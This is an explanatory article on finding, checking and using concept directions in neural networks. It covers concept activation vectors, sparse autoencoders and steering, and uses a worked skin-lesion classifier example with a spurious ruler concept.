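# Using concept directions to diagnose, explain and edit neural networks

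## What a concept direction is and what it could be used for

A neural network learns its task from examples, so nobody specifies the meaning of the thousands of numbers it computes between the input and the answer. A concept direction is a combination of these numbers that researchers take to represent a recognisable concept, such as "ruler in the photo" or "medical emergency". If the combination is right, researchers can use it to measure how strongly the concept is present in the network's numbers for a given input. They can also raise or lower that amount and see how this affects the answer.

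Concept directions are of practical interest because they could help repair models. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes how concept-based explanations can reveal a model's hidden biases, then reviews methods that use the same concepts to correct the model. To understand how this works, one needs to know what the numbers inside a model are and why a direction among them might mean anything.

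### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. Each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer gives the answer. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

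For a given input, a layer computes a list of d numbers called its activation, written h here. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space of d dimensions. In a simple chain of layers, the later layers compute the answer from h alone, so any information about the input that affects the answer must be present in h in some form.

Each entry in the list is a neuron. Some neurons stand for a single concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves, but adds that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A direction can combine many neurons, so it is a more promising candidate for representing a single concept.

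Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads this vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. The running sum, called the residual stream, is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

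Every layer adds to the stream, so a researcher who adds a vector to it is doing the same kind of thing the layers do. The stream's coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the stream, rotate all the weights that touch it to match, and the model would behave as before. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the seventeenth coordinate means, but a direction that is rotated along with the stream keeps its meaning. The stream is also crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

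### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. Written out:

h ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of the first concept and c₁ is the amount of that concept in the input, such as a photograph. The activation has to depend linearly on the amounts, but the amounts can depend on the input in an arbitrarily complicated way.

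To measure a concept, we take the dot product of the activation with a reading direction, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To change the concept, we add a multiple of a writing direction (w₁ in the formula) to the activation. The best vector for measuring a concept may not be the one along which the concept moves the activation, and the difference becomes important when concepts overlap.

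There are decent reasons to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is already linear, as Elhage and colleagues argue in their work on toy models, so a direction is a natural format for it, and a later layer can pick one out in a single step. The best-known early example comes from word vectors. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result lies near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that success on such analogies depends on the test. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of one collection and under 30% of a larger one.

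The same survey describes a more instructive case, a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained linear probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to identify what was on each square. Probes that had to distinguish black stones from white ones were right 62–75% of the time, while probes that had to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% in a middle layer. The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms of the current player and the opponent rather than the colors a person would try first.

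Other concepts have no obvious description as a single direction. Lee and colleagues list days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie along a spiral. In two models, researchers found a linear map that worked from country to capital, but none from company to chief executive. The pairs for which a map worked were those that often occurred together in the training text.

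This evidence rules out the strong form of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions. The weak form, that some are, is safe but not very informative, because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims because studies differ in which representations they count as the same. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should name one concept, one model, one layer and one set of test inputs. It makes sense to read a phrase like "the ruler direction" this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that a direction approximates some concepts well over a useful range and fails for many others.

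### More concepts than dimensions

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another. Concepts stored along perpendicular directions do not interfere with each other, but a network that stored all its concepts this way could hold only d of them. The superposition hypothesis is that networks hold more by using almost perpendicular directions, which can far outnumber d when d is large. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers have to read them out linearly.

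Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed superposition in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it began to represent more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. Rarity helps because features that are seldom active together seldom interfere with each other. The researchers thought it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

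The price of overlap is easy to write down. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split a measurement of the first concept, with reading direction v₁, into its parts. Leaving out a term for noise, they are:

v₁·h = (v₁·w₁)c₁ + (v₁·w₂)c₂ + (v₁·w₃)c₃ + …

The first term is the signal, and the others are cross-talk, which other concepts add to the measurement because their directions are not perpendicular to v₁. Suppose three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If all three concepts are present in equal amounts, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method of reading it can distinguish this input from one that contains none of the three.

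Overlap also makes it harder to edit one concept without affecting others. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes this point and separates two causes of overlap. Some overlap is an accident of how the network packs many concepts into limited space, while some reflects a real connection in the data and is harder to dismiss as noise. For example, if doctors tend to lay a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, "ruler" and "suspicious lesion" may share part of their direction because they often appear in the same images.

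### Bottleneck models, spurious concepts and edits

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids the search for directions by building the concepts into the model. It first predicts a set of named concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this design on grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species, and found that accuracy rose substantially when a person corrected the model's concept errors during use. CBMs usually need training data with concept labels. Another weakness, noted in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is that undesired information can leak through the bottleneck along with the named concepts.

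A spurious concept predicts the answer in the training data but should not be used to decide it. Skin photographs contain many possible examples. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* reports rulers, coloured circular markers, gel bubbles and doctors' pen marks in a widely used public archive, and warns that these can produce false correlations. A network that uses them may score well on photographs from the same archive and badly on photographs from other sources.

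An edit is a deliberate change to a model aimed at one concept or rule. It can change the model's activations as it runs, which researchers call steering, or change its weights, which makes the edit last. Any change in behaviour outside the target is a side effect.

### From finding directions to using them

Researchers have two main ways to find directions. They can train a linear classifier on examples with and without a concept, which gives a concept activation vector (CAV). They can also train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that splits activations into a large dictionary of directions without using labels. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of up to 34 million directions. These included directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code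 and deception. About 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active on a sample of ten million tokens.

A catalogue of features does not show how the model uses them. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of a deception feature, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For the features they examined closely, they looked for evidence that the concept is present when the feature is active and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

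The second kind is necessary because the first is too easy to get. Because a probe learns separately from the network it examines, it may pick up a correlation in the activations that the network never uses (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*). The problem is worse for sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that a direction comes from the network rather than from the method.

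Lee and colleagues distinguish between a concept's formation and its use. A concept is formed if it can be read from the activation, and used if the rest of the network relies on it to produce the output. Only an intervention can establish use, which is why researchers began using editing to test the directions they found. But a strong push along a direction may change the output even if that direction plays little part in the model's normal computation. The evidence is stronger if the direction also predicts the results of changes that weren't used to find it.

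These uses could form a loop. A researcher finds candidate directions, uses them to diagnose why a model fails on some group of inputs, and explains single decisions by the concepts that drove them. She then corrects the model along the directions identified by the diagnosis and checks whether the failure is gone and whether anything else has changed. She also learns from this check which directions were real. If removing the "ruler" direction fixes the errors on photographs with rulers and changes nothing else, she has some reason to trust the label. If the errors remain, the label may be wrong, or the network may get the same information another way. If unrelated answers change, the direction probably represents more than the labelled concept.

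### An example with two dimensions

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, and its last activation has only two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂). The first concept, "irregular border", has direction a = (1, 0). It is legitimate because border irregularity is one of the four criteria in the ABCD rule for melanoma, along with asymmetry, colour and diameter (*Segmentation and classification of skin lesions using hybrid deep learning method*). The second concept, "ruler in photo", has direction r = (0.6, 0.8) and is spurious.

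Both directions have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, whereas perpendicular directions would have a dot product of 0. Each unit of "ruler" therefore adds 0.6 to h₁, the coordinate along which "irregular border" lies. Two dimensions are enough for two concepts to have perpendicular directions, so the overlap here is not due to a lack of dimensions.

The classifier computes the score h₁ + h₂ − 2 and answers "malignant" if the score is positive.

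| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| True diagnosis | benign | malignant |
| Ruler in the photo | yes | no |
| Activation | 0.5a + 2r = (1.7, 1.6) | 3a = (3, 0) |
| Score | 1.7 + 1.6 − 2 = 1.3 | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 |
| Classifier's answer | malignant (wrong) | malignant (right) |

We know the amounts 0.5, 2 and 3 because the example is invented. Someone inspecting a real classifier has the photographs, activations and scores, and must work out the directions first. A stricter threshold would not help. The benign lesion in Case A scores higher than the cancer in Case B, so any threshold that clears Case A also misses the cancer.

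## Finding candidate directions

If someone inspecting the lesion classifier already suspects that it relies on rulers, she can sort some photographs by whether they show a ruler, then compare the activations of the two groups. If she has no specific concept in mind, she needs a method that finds candidate directions from the activations alone. This usually takes more effort, and she still has to work out what each direction represents.

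### Directions from labelled examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). To find one, the analyst collects a positive set of inputs that show the concept and a negative set, often of random inputs. She records the network's activations for both sets at one layer and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. For an activation vector h, the classifier computes v·h + b and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive. The CAV is the vector v, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary where v·h + b = 0.

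The procedure takes little effort. It can be applied to a trained network, the concept need not be one of the network's classes, and some experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. Choosing the examples is the hard part, because the CAV reflects whatever distinguishes the two sets. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures from the category "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three highest-ranked pictures showed pinstripes, perhaps because executives wear suits and ties. Even two random sets of images produce a CAV, so researchers need a separate check that a CAV represents the concept it is named after before they rely on it.

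The direction also depends on the choice of negative examples. CAVs for brown hair and black hair are often far from perpendicular, because the two concepts have a lot in common. To isolate the colour, the analyst can use pictures of black hair as the negatives for brown hair, which gives a relative CAV. The negatives for "ruler" should likewise be lesion photographs without rulers, because random pictures would give a direction that partly represents "photograph of skin".

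An even simpler method is the difference of class means. The analyst averages the activations of each set and subtracts:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average with the concept and μ₋ is the average without it. This method requires no training. For language models, researchers often use pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, give the example of a sentence with "she" and the same sentence with "he" instead. Averaging the differences within such pairs gives a direction for gender that does not depend on the topic or style of the sentences.

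### Concepts from image patches

Several methods for image classifiers look for content that recurs across pictures, so nobody has to name a concept in advance. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues describe the main ones in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) cuts the pictures of one class into segments, fills in the area around each segment with a plain colour, and enlarges the result to the size the network expects. It then clusters the segments' activations, typically into 25 groups, and uses each group as the positive set for a CAV. On lesion photographs, one group might consist of pieces of ruler and another of pen marks.

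Filled-in and enlarged segments look unlike the pictures in the training data, which can distort the activations, and enlarging them also discards their original scale. A later method, CRAFT, uses square patches, which need enlarging but no filling in. It also replaces clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation. The activations of n patches form a table H with one row per patch, and the method looks for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

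H ≈ CW

The rows of W are k directions, and each row of C lists how much of each direction one patch contains. Factorisation thus applies the formula from the linear representation hypothesis to many patches at once. Clustering assigns each patch to one group, while factorisation can describe a patch as mostly ruler with a little skin.

The analyst has to choose the number of concepts, k, beforehand. Grobrügge and colleagues consider the usual values, such as 10 or 25, arbitrary. Their method sets k from the average number of segments that a segmentation model finds per image. It also allows a concept to occupy several dimensions, which helps when a single direction is too narrow.

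### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder applies a similar idea to the activations of a whole layer, with thousands or millions of directions. It has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for each feature:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to these strengths to reconstruct the activation:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each feature i therefore has two vectors, eᵢ in the encoder and dᵢ in the decoder. Training adjusts both, along with the constants bᵢ and b, to minimise the following loss over a large sample of activations:

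‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much it counts. Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the strengths tiny and the vectors long.

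The sparsity penalty largely determines which directions the autoencoder learns. When there are more features than dimensions, many different sets of directions could reconstruct the activations perfectly. The penalty favours sets that need only a few directions per input. This assumes that each input contains only a few of the concepts the network represents. If that assumption is wrong for some concept, training does not push the autoencoder to give that concept its own direction.

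Penalising total strength also weakens features that ought to be active. Newer designs control which features are active separately from how strong they are. TopK autoencoders keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders give each feature its own threshold, set strengths below it to zero and leave those above it unchanged. Their loss penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) chose JumpReLU for *Gemma Scope 2* because it had performed slightly better in earlier comparisons.

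### The size and cost of dictionaries

The 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is among the largest described. Open dictionaries, which outsiders can download, are smaller but cover more layers and models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents a set of them that the Qwen team made for its own language models.

| | Models | Layers | Features per dictionary | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
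| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | one, halfway through | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | all, but only four for the widest | 16,000 to 1 million | about 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | all | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

Researchers also use Llama Scope, whose dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B hold 32,000 or 128,000 features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines how stable SAE features are in Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2.

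Many of the features in a large dictionary can be inactive. The largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues has only about 12 million active features. The inactive share was much lower in their smaller dictionaries, at 2% of the 1 million features in one and 35% of the 4 million in the other. The Qwen team added a term to the loss to prevent inactive features and reports a negligible number of them in almost all its dictionaries. Even the active features do not describe the activation completely. Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions of Claude's activations captured at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

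The compute needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some plots, so the compute it used is hard to estimate. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the first Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored activations, roughly five times as much, and over a trillion trained parameters. Each dictionary fits one layer of one model, so a new model needs new dictionaries, although the Gemma team could start the dictionaries for its chat models from those for the base models.

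Someone who downloads an open dictionary doesn't have to train one but still has to find the right feature in it. One way is to have a language model write a short description of every feature. Another, which *Qwen-Scope* describes, is to run two contrasting sets of texts through the model, compare each feature's average strength on them, and pick the features with the largest difference. The second method needs the same kind of labelled examples as a CAV.

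*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines labels and a dictionary from the start. It uses one model to detect whether each concept on a list appears in an image and another to mark where. It trains the first part of an autoencoder to predict these labels from the activations and to reconstruct the activations from the predictions. A second part then learns, without labels, to reconstruct what is left over. In a test with facial concepts, the labelled part reconstructed faces better than backgrounds, as it should, with an error about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high on the background as on the face, compared with a ratio of about 1 for an older method. The method needs a label for every listed concept on every training image, and any mistakes the labelling models make become part of the directions.

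### Reading and writing directions

In the lesion example, the ruler has direction r = (0.6, 0.8) and an irregular border has direction a = (1, 0). The dot product of an activation with r measures the ruler plus cross-talk from the irregular border. Case B's photograph contains no ruler, but its activation, (3, 0), gives a dot product of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, all of it from the border.

A good reading direction v should give 1 for each unit of ruler and 0 for any amount of irregular border, so v·r = 1 and v·a = 0. Because v·a = 0, the first entry of v is 0. Then v·r = 1 makes the second entry 1/0.8, so v = (0, 1.25).

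| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| True amount of ruler | 2 | 0 |
| Reading with r | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Reading with v | 2 | 0 |

The writing direction is still r, because a ruler moves the activation along r. To remove the ruler from a photograph's activation, we measure its amount with v and subtract that many units of r. Case A becomes (0.5, 0), which contains only the slightly irregular border, and its score falls from 1.3 to −1.5, so the classifier correctly answers "benign". Case B does not change. Using r for both steps would subtract 1.8 units of r from Case B, even though it contains no ruler. Its score would fall from 1 to about −1.5, and the classifier would miss the cancer.

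The methods for labelled data differ in which of these directions they tend to find. Suppose irregular borders are equally common in photographs with and without rulers. Their contributions to the two averages cancel, and the difference of means points along r, the writing direction. A linear classifier has to separate the two sets even though the amount of border varies within each of them. This variation moves activations along a, so the best boundary runs parallel to a, and the vector perpendicular to it points along v. A standard formula, Fisher's linear discriminant, makes the connection explicit:

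v ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary within each set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks components along directions in which the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the two methods give the same direction.

The difference of means is a good writing direction only if the two sets are otherwise balanced. Suppose photographs with rulers have, on average, two more units of ruler and one more unit of irregular border than photographs without rulers, because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. The difference of means is then 2r + a = (2.2, 1.6) instead of 2r = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it would also remove evidence of cancer. The analyst can avoid this by matching the two sets on the kind of lesion they show.

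An SAE learns both vectors for each feature, the encoder vector eᵢ for reading and the decoder vector dᵢ for writing. McDougall and colleagues start the encoder vectors as copies of the decoder vectors, then let training move them apart. An ideal SAE for the lesion classifier would have decoder vectors a and r and encoder vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The −0.75 only cancels the contribution of rulers and does not describe what an irregular border looks like in the activation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) draw on a 2014 result by Haufe and colleagues to warn more generally that a vector that detects a signal well may also reflect other things. They therefore use the decoder vector to represent the concept.

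The cancellation is exact here because there are only two concepts in two dimensions. With more concepts than dimensions, some cross-talk remains, but the encoder's thresholds can remove it if it is weak.

### Learning directions from gradients

Drechsel and Herbold tested how well different directions serve for detecting a concept and for changing the model's output. They worked with language models and used pairs of words that fit the same gap in a sentence, such as "she" and "he". For each word, they recorded three things:

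- the activation once the word is in place;
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation just before the word;
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights.

The loss here is low when the model gives the word a high probability, and its gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each number changed slightly. The researchers turned each kind of record into a direction in two ways: averaging the differences between paired words, and training a small encoder and decoder with a single number between them. They compared the resulting six methods with the best-matching feature from ready-made SAEs on 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

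The detection score is the lowest of several measures of how well a direction separates the concept from neutral text and from competing concepts. The intervention score averages how much the target word's probability rises after a push towards it and falls after a push away. Pushes were allowed only if they kept a measure of general language ability within 1% of its original value.

Activation averages were best at detection, and gradients were best at intervention. The table shows both scores, in percent and percentage points, for one of the models, Qwen-3.5-2B. In the third task, the model has to complete a sentence like "As Carl and Maria left the consulate, Carl gave a fridge to" with the right name.

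| Direction | "She" or "he" | Country of a city | Right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged activations | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 8.0 | 100 / 19.8 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 100 / 0.9 | 100 / 0.3 | 100 / 0.5 |
| SAE feature | 97.9 / 20.1 | 80.4 / 5.0 | 99.9 / 4.2 |
| Averaged activation gradients | 88.7 / 23.4 | 82.0 / 17.4 | 99.0 / 40.0 |
| Averaged weight gradients | 100 / 12.8 | 96.1 / 21.3 | 99.5 / 49.0 |

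The probe, which is built like a CAV, detects all three concepts perfectly but barely changes the output, as expected of a reading direction. This is only a tendency, however. In another model, Mistral-7B, pushing along the probe's weights changed the country task by 43 points, about twice as much as averaged activations did. Across all models and tasks, activation gradients had roughly twice the effect of activation averages, but this advantage largely disappeared when all layers were used together instead of a selected layer.

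Part of the gap may come from where the researchers took the measurements. The text before the blank is identical for "she" and "he", so the activations differ only once the word is in place, but an intervention has to act earlier. The researchers checked this with the SAEs, which do not need the word in place. Choosing features from the earlier position raised the SAEs' average intervention score from 5 to 7.5 points, still far below the scores of the gradient methods.

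The gradients' success also warrants caution because a gradient points where the output changes fastest, whatever concept lies in that direction. In the lesion classifier, the gradient of the score is (1, 1) for every photograph. Moving along it changes the answer efficiently, but it matches neither the ruler direction nor the irregular-border direction. Similarly, adding averaged weight gradients to the model resembles one large step of ordinary training on the target words, so it should raise their probability. A high intervention score may be enough for editing, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents the concept. The test also covered only the next word, so the effects on longer answers are unknown.

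The SAEs had the lowest average intervention score, but this may be partly due to how the researchers picked the features. Jørgensen and Hansen picked theirs by matching features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and keeping those with a measurable effect on the output. On AxBench, a benchmark that scores whole responses, their features steered the model almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but less well than asking for the concept in the prompt.

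### Labels or a dictionary

An analyst who already suspects a particular concept should start with labeled examples. With a few dozen photographs that contain rulers and comparable ones that don't, she can compute a classifier vector to measure the ruler concept and a difference of means to add or remove it. A dictionary might have no usable feature for the concept. In the emotion task, Drechsel and Herbold could not find an SAE feature for some models, while the methods that used labels still detected the emotion to some degree. Failing to find a concept in a dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the network does not represent it.

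If a practitioner does not suspect a particular concept of causing the model's failures, she does not know what to label, so a dictionary is the better choice. She can run the inputs on which the model fails and look for features that are unusually active on them. This is practical for a language model with a publicly available dictionary. For her own image classifier, she can first try factorising the activations of patches, which takes less compute than training an SAE. Once a feature or a group of patches suggests a concept, she can collect labelled examples of it and build the direction from those.

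## Checking that a direction matches its name

An analyst who trains a CAV on photographs with rulers will call the resulting direction "ruler", and she will name a dictionary feature after whatever the inputs that activate it seem to have in common. Both names are guesses, and a wrong one can lead her to remove part of "irregular border" from the lesion classifier when she meant to remove "ruler". Several checks can expose a wrong name, but they catch different mistakes, so a direction that passes one may still fail another.

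### How features get their names

SAE features are usually labelled automatically. A program runs a large amount of text through the model, collects the passages on which a feature is most active, and asks a second language model what they have in common. Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the answer is often a broad summary of text that happens to occur together. It describes when the feature is active, but not how the model's output would change without the feature.

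Liu and Deng look for names in the model's weights instead. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token. Replacing the activation with a feature's decoder vector shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, these include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". The method needs no text and no second language model, but it only works for features tied to particular words. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified, using thresholds that the researchers set partly by inspection. Almost none qualified in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, because features there tend to detect incoming tokens rather than predict the next one.

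Jørgensen and Hansen take feature names from the tags that people gave their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each post and feature, they compute the firing frequency, which is the share of the post's tokens on which the feature is active. If this share is above a threshold, they count the feature as predicting the tag. They try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the one with the best score:

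F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts on which the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. In the ordinary F1 score, w is 1, and the result depends on how common the tag is. The calibrated version makes tags comparable by scoring each one as if it appeared on the same share of posts, π₀. If its real share is π, then

w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

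The researchers set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. This favours high thresholds, which pick out posts that keep returning to a topic. The researchers think this suits the data because authors often don't tag topics they mention only in passing.

The pipeline then discards tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, which estimates how well a feature can steer the model. It keeps the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. Removing the output-score filter only modestly changed how well the features steered Gemma 2, so many features matched to a tag could produce its topic even without the filter. This result may not carry over to other models, since the researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with features from Llama Scope.

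### False alarms and misses

The simplest check is to collect new examples and see whether the direction responds to the concept and to little else. Precision is the share of inputs activating the direction that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the direction. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that a feature with high precision but low recall, or the reverse, probably represents a broader, narrower or neighbouring concept. A "ruler" feature that is active on every ruler but also on pen marks and coloured stickers may represent "something a doctor added to the picture". If it is active only on rulers but misses a third of them, it may represent one type of ruler.

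SAE features can also miss cases because of how the dictionary divides up a concept. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) mentions feature absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. The analyst won't notice this if she looks only at the inputs that activate the feature most. She also has to look at inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the feature.

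For a CAV, the corresponding test is accuracy on examples held out from training. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained CAVs for a melanoma classifier. The CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were right 80–90% of the time. Those for medical concepts, such as irregular vascular structures, were right only 50–65% of the time when the negatives were random pictures, and guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were pictures without the structure in question.

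Even an accurate CAV may respond to a second concept as well, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They demonstrated it with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. They trained three networks on versions that differed in how closely red went with triangles:

- When all combinations were equally common, the CAVs for red and triangle showed no positive similarity.
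- When triangles were the only red shapes, the similarity was small but positive.
- When red and triangles occurred only together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

Entanglement can make an irrelevant concept look important. A TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along a CAV raises the network's score for that class. In the second network, red had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on colour. The red CAV seems to have scored high because it pointed partly towards "triangle".

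An analyst can look for entanglement by checking whether any two of her concepts' CAVs are more similar than they should be. In the melanoma classifier, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a positive similarity to only one other CAV, the one for irregular vascular structures, which is the opposite concept. The researchers suspect that this is because both CAVs used the same negative examples, pictures without vascular structures. Each CAV may therefore partly represent "vascular structures of any kind". The researchers concluded that the TCAV scores for the medical concepts could not be interpreted, even though many of them looked medically sensible. Using irregular structures as the negatives for regular ones might help, as with brown and black hair.

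### Pushing along the direction

If a direction represents a concept, adding more of it should usually produce more of the concept. Researchers often test this with a single push of typical strength, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this is not enough. In their steering grid, they test a range of positive and negative strengths and compare a single feature with several at once and with random directions.

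In Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, they found a feature that was most active on statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions" and named it "AI self-disclaimer". They then steered the model with it while asking the model questions about itself. The table compares this feature with one labelled "humans creating art", for which they counted answers with philosophical vocabulary. For scale, the activations at this layer had an average length of about 1,577.

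| Strength of the push | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI self-disclaimer": answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| "Humans creating art": answers with philosophical words | 0% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 92% |

The second feature behaved roughly as hoped, but pushing towards "AI self-disclaimer" removed the disclaimers. At +500, the model instead talked about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". The label described the context in which the feature is normally active, but not the effect of a stronger push.

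The evidence from Qwen is messy because only 12 of the 96 contemplative answers were free of serious repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives a cleaner example. Pushing it by −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text remained about as varied as before.

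It is unclear how common such features are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further convincing case, but Qwen's text broke down at the strengths needed to change its style.

The warning sign is that a concept becomes rarer as the model is pushed harder towards it. The analyst then has to check whether the model has switched to another behaviour or stopped writing sensible text. For another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", philosophical words almost vanished at a strength of +1000, but 89% of the answers were word loops or nonsense. Standard detectors of broken text can miss milder damage. In some settings, they flagged nothing even though word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level.

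Automatic judges that score whether an answer includes the concept also make mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with an ornithology feature, the model described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird", and the judge gave this answer zero points. Reading a sample of the answers before rejecting a name can help catch such mistakes.

### New seeds, data and layers

A direction may depend on arbitrary details of the method that found it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and several SAE designs. TopK autoencoders were less stable than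 older ones that penalize total activation strength, even at the same sparsity.

An analyst who trains a second dictionary may find no counterpart to the "ruler" feature from her first. The feature may still be useful, because there can be several good ways to split the same activations. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses. If the feature passes the other checks, she can still measure or steer with it, but she shouldn't claim that the model has exactly one unit for rulers.

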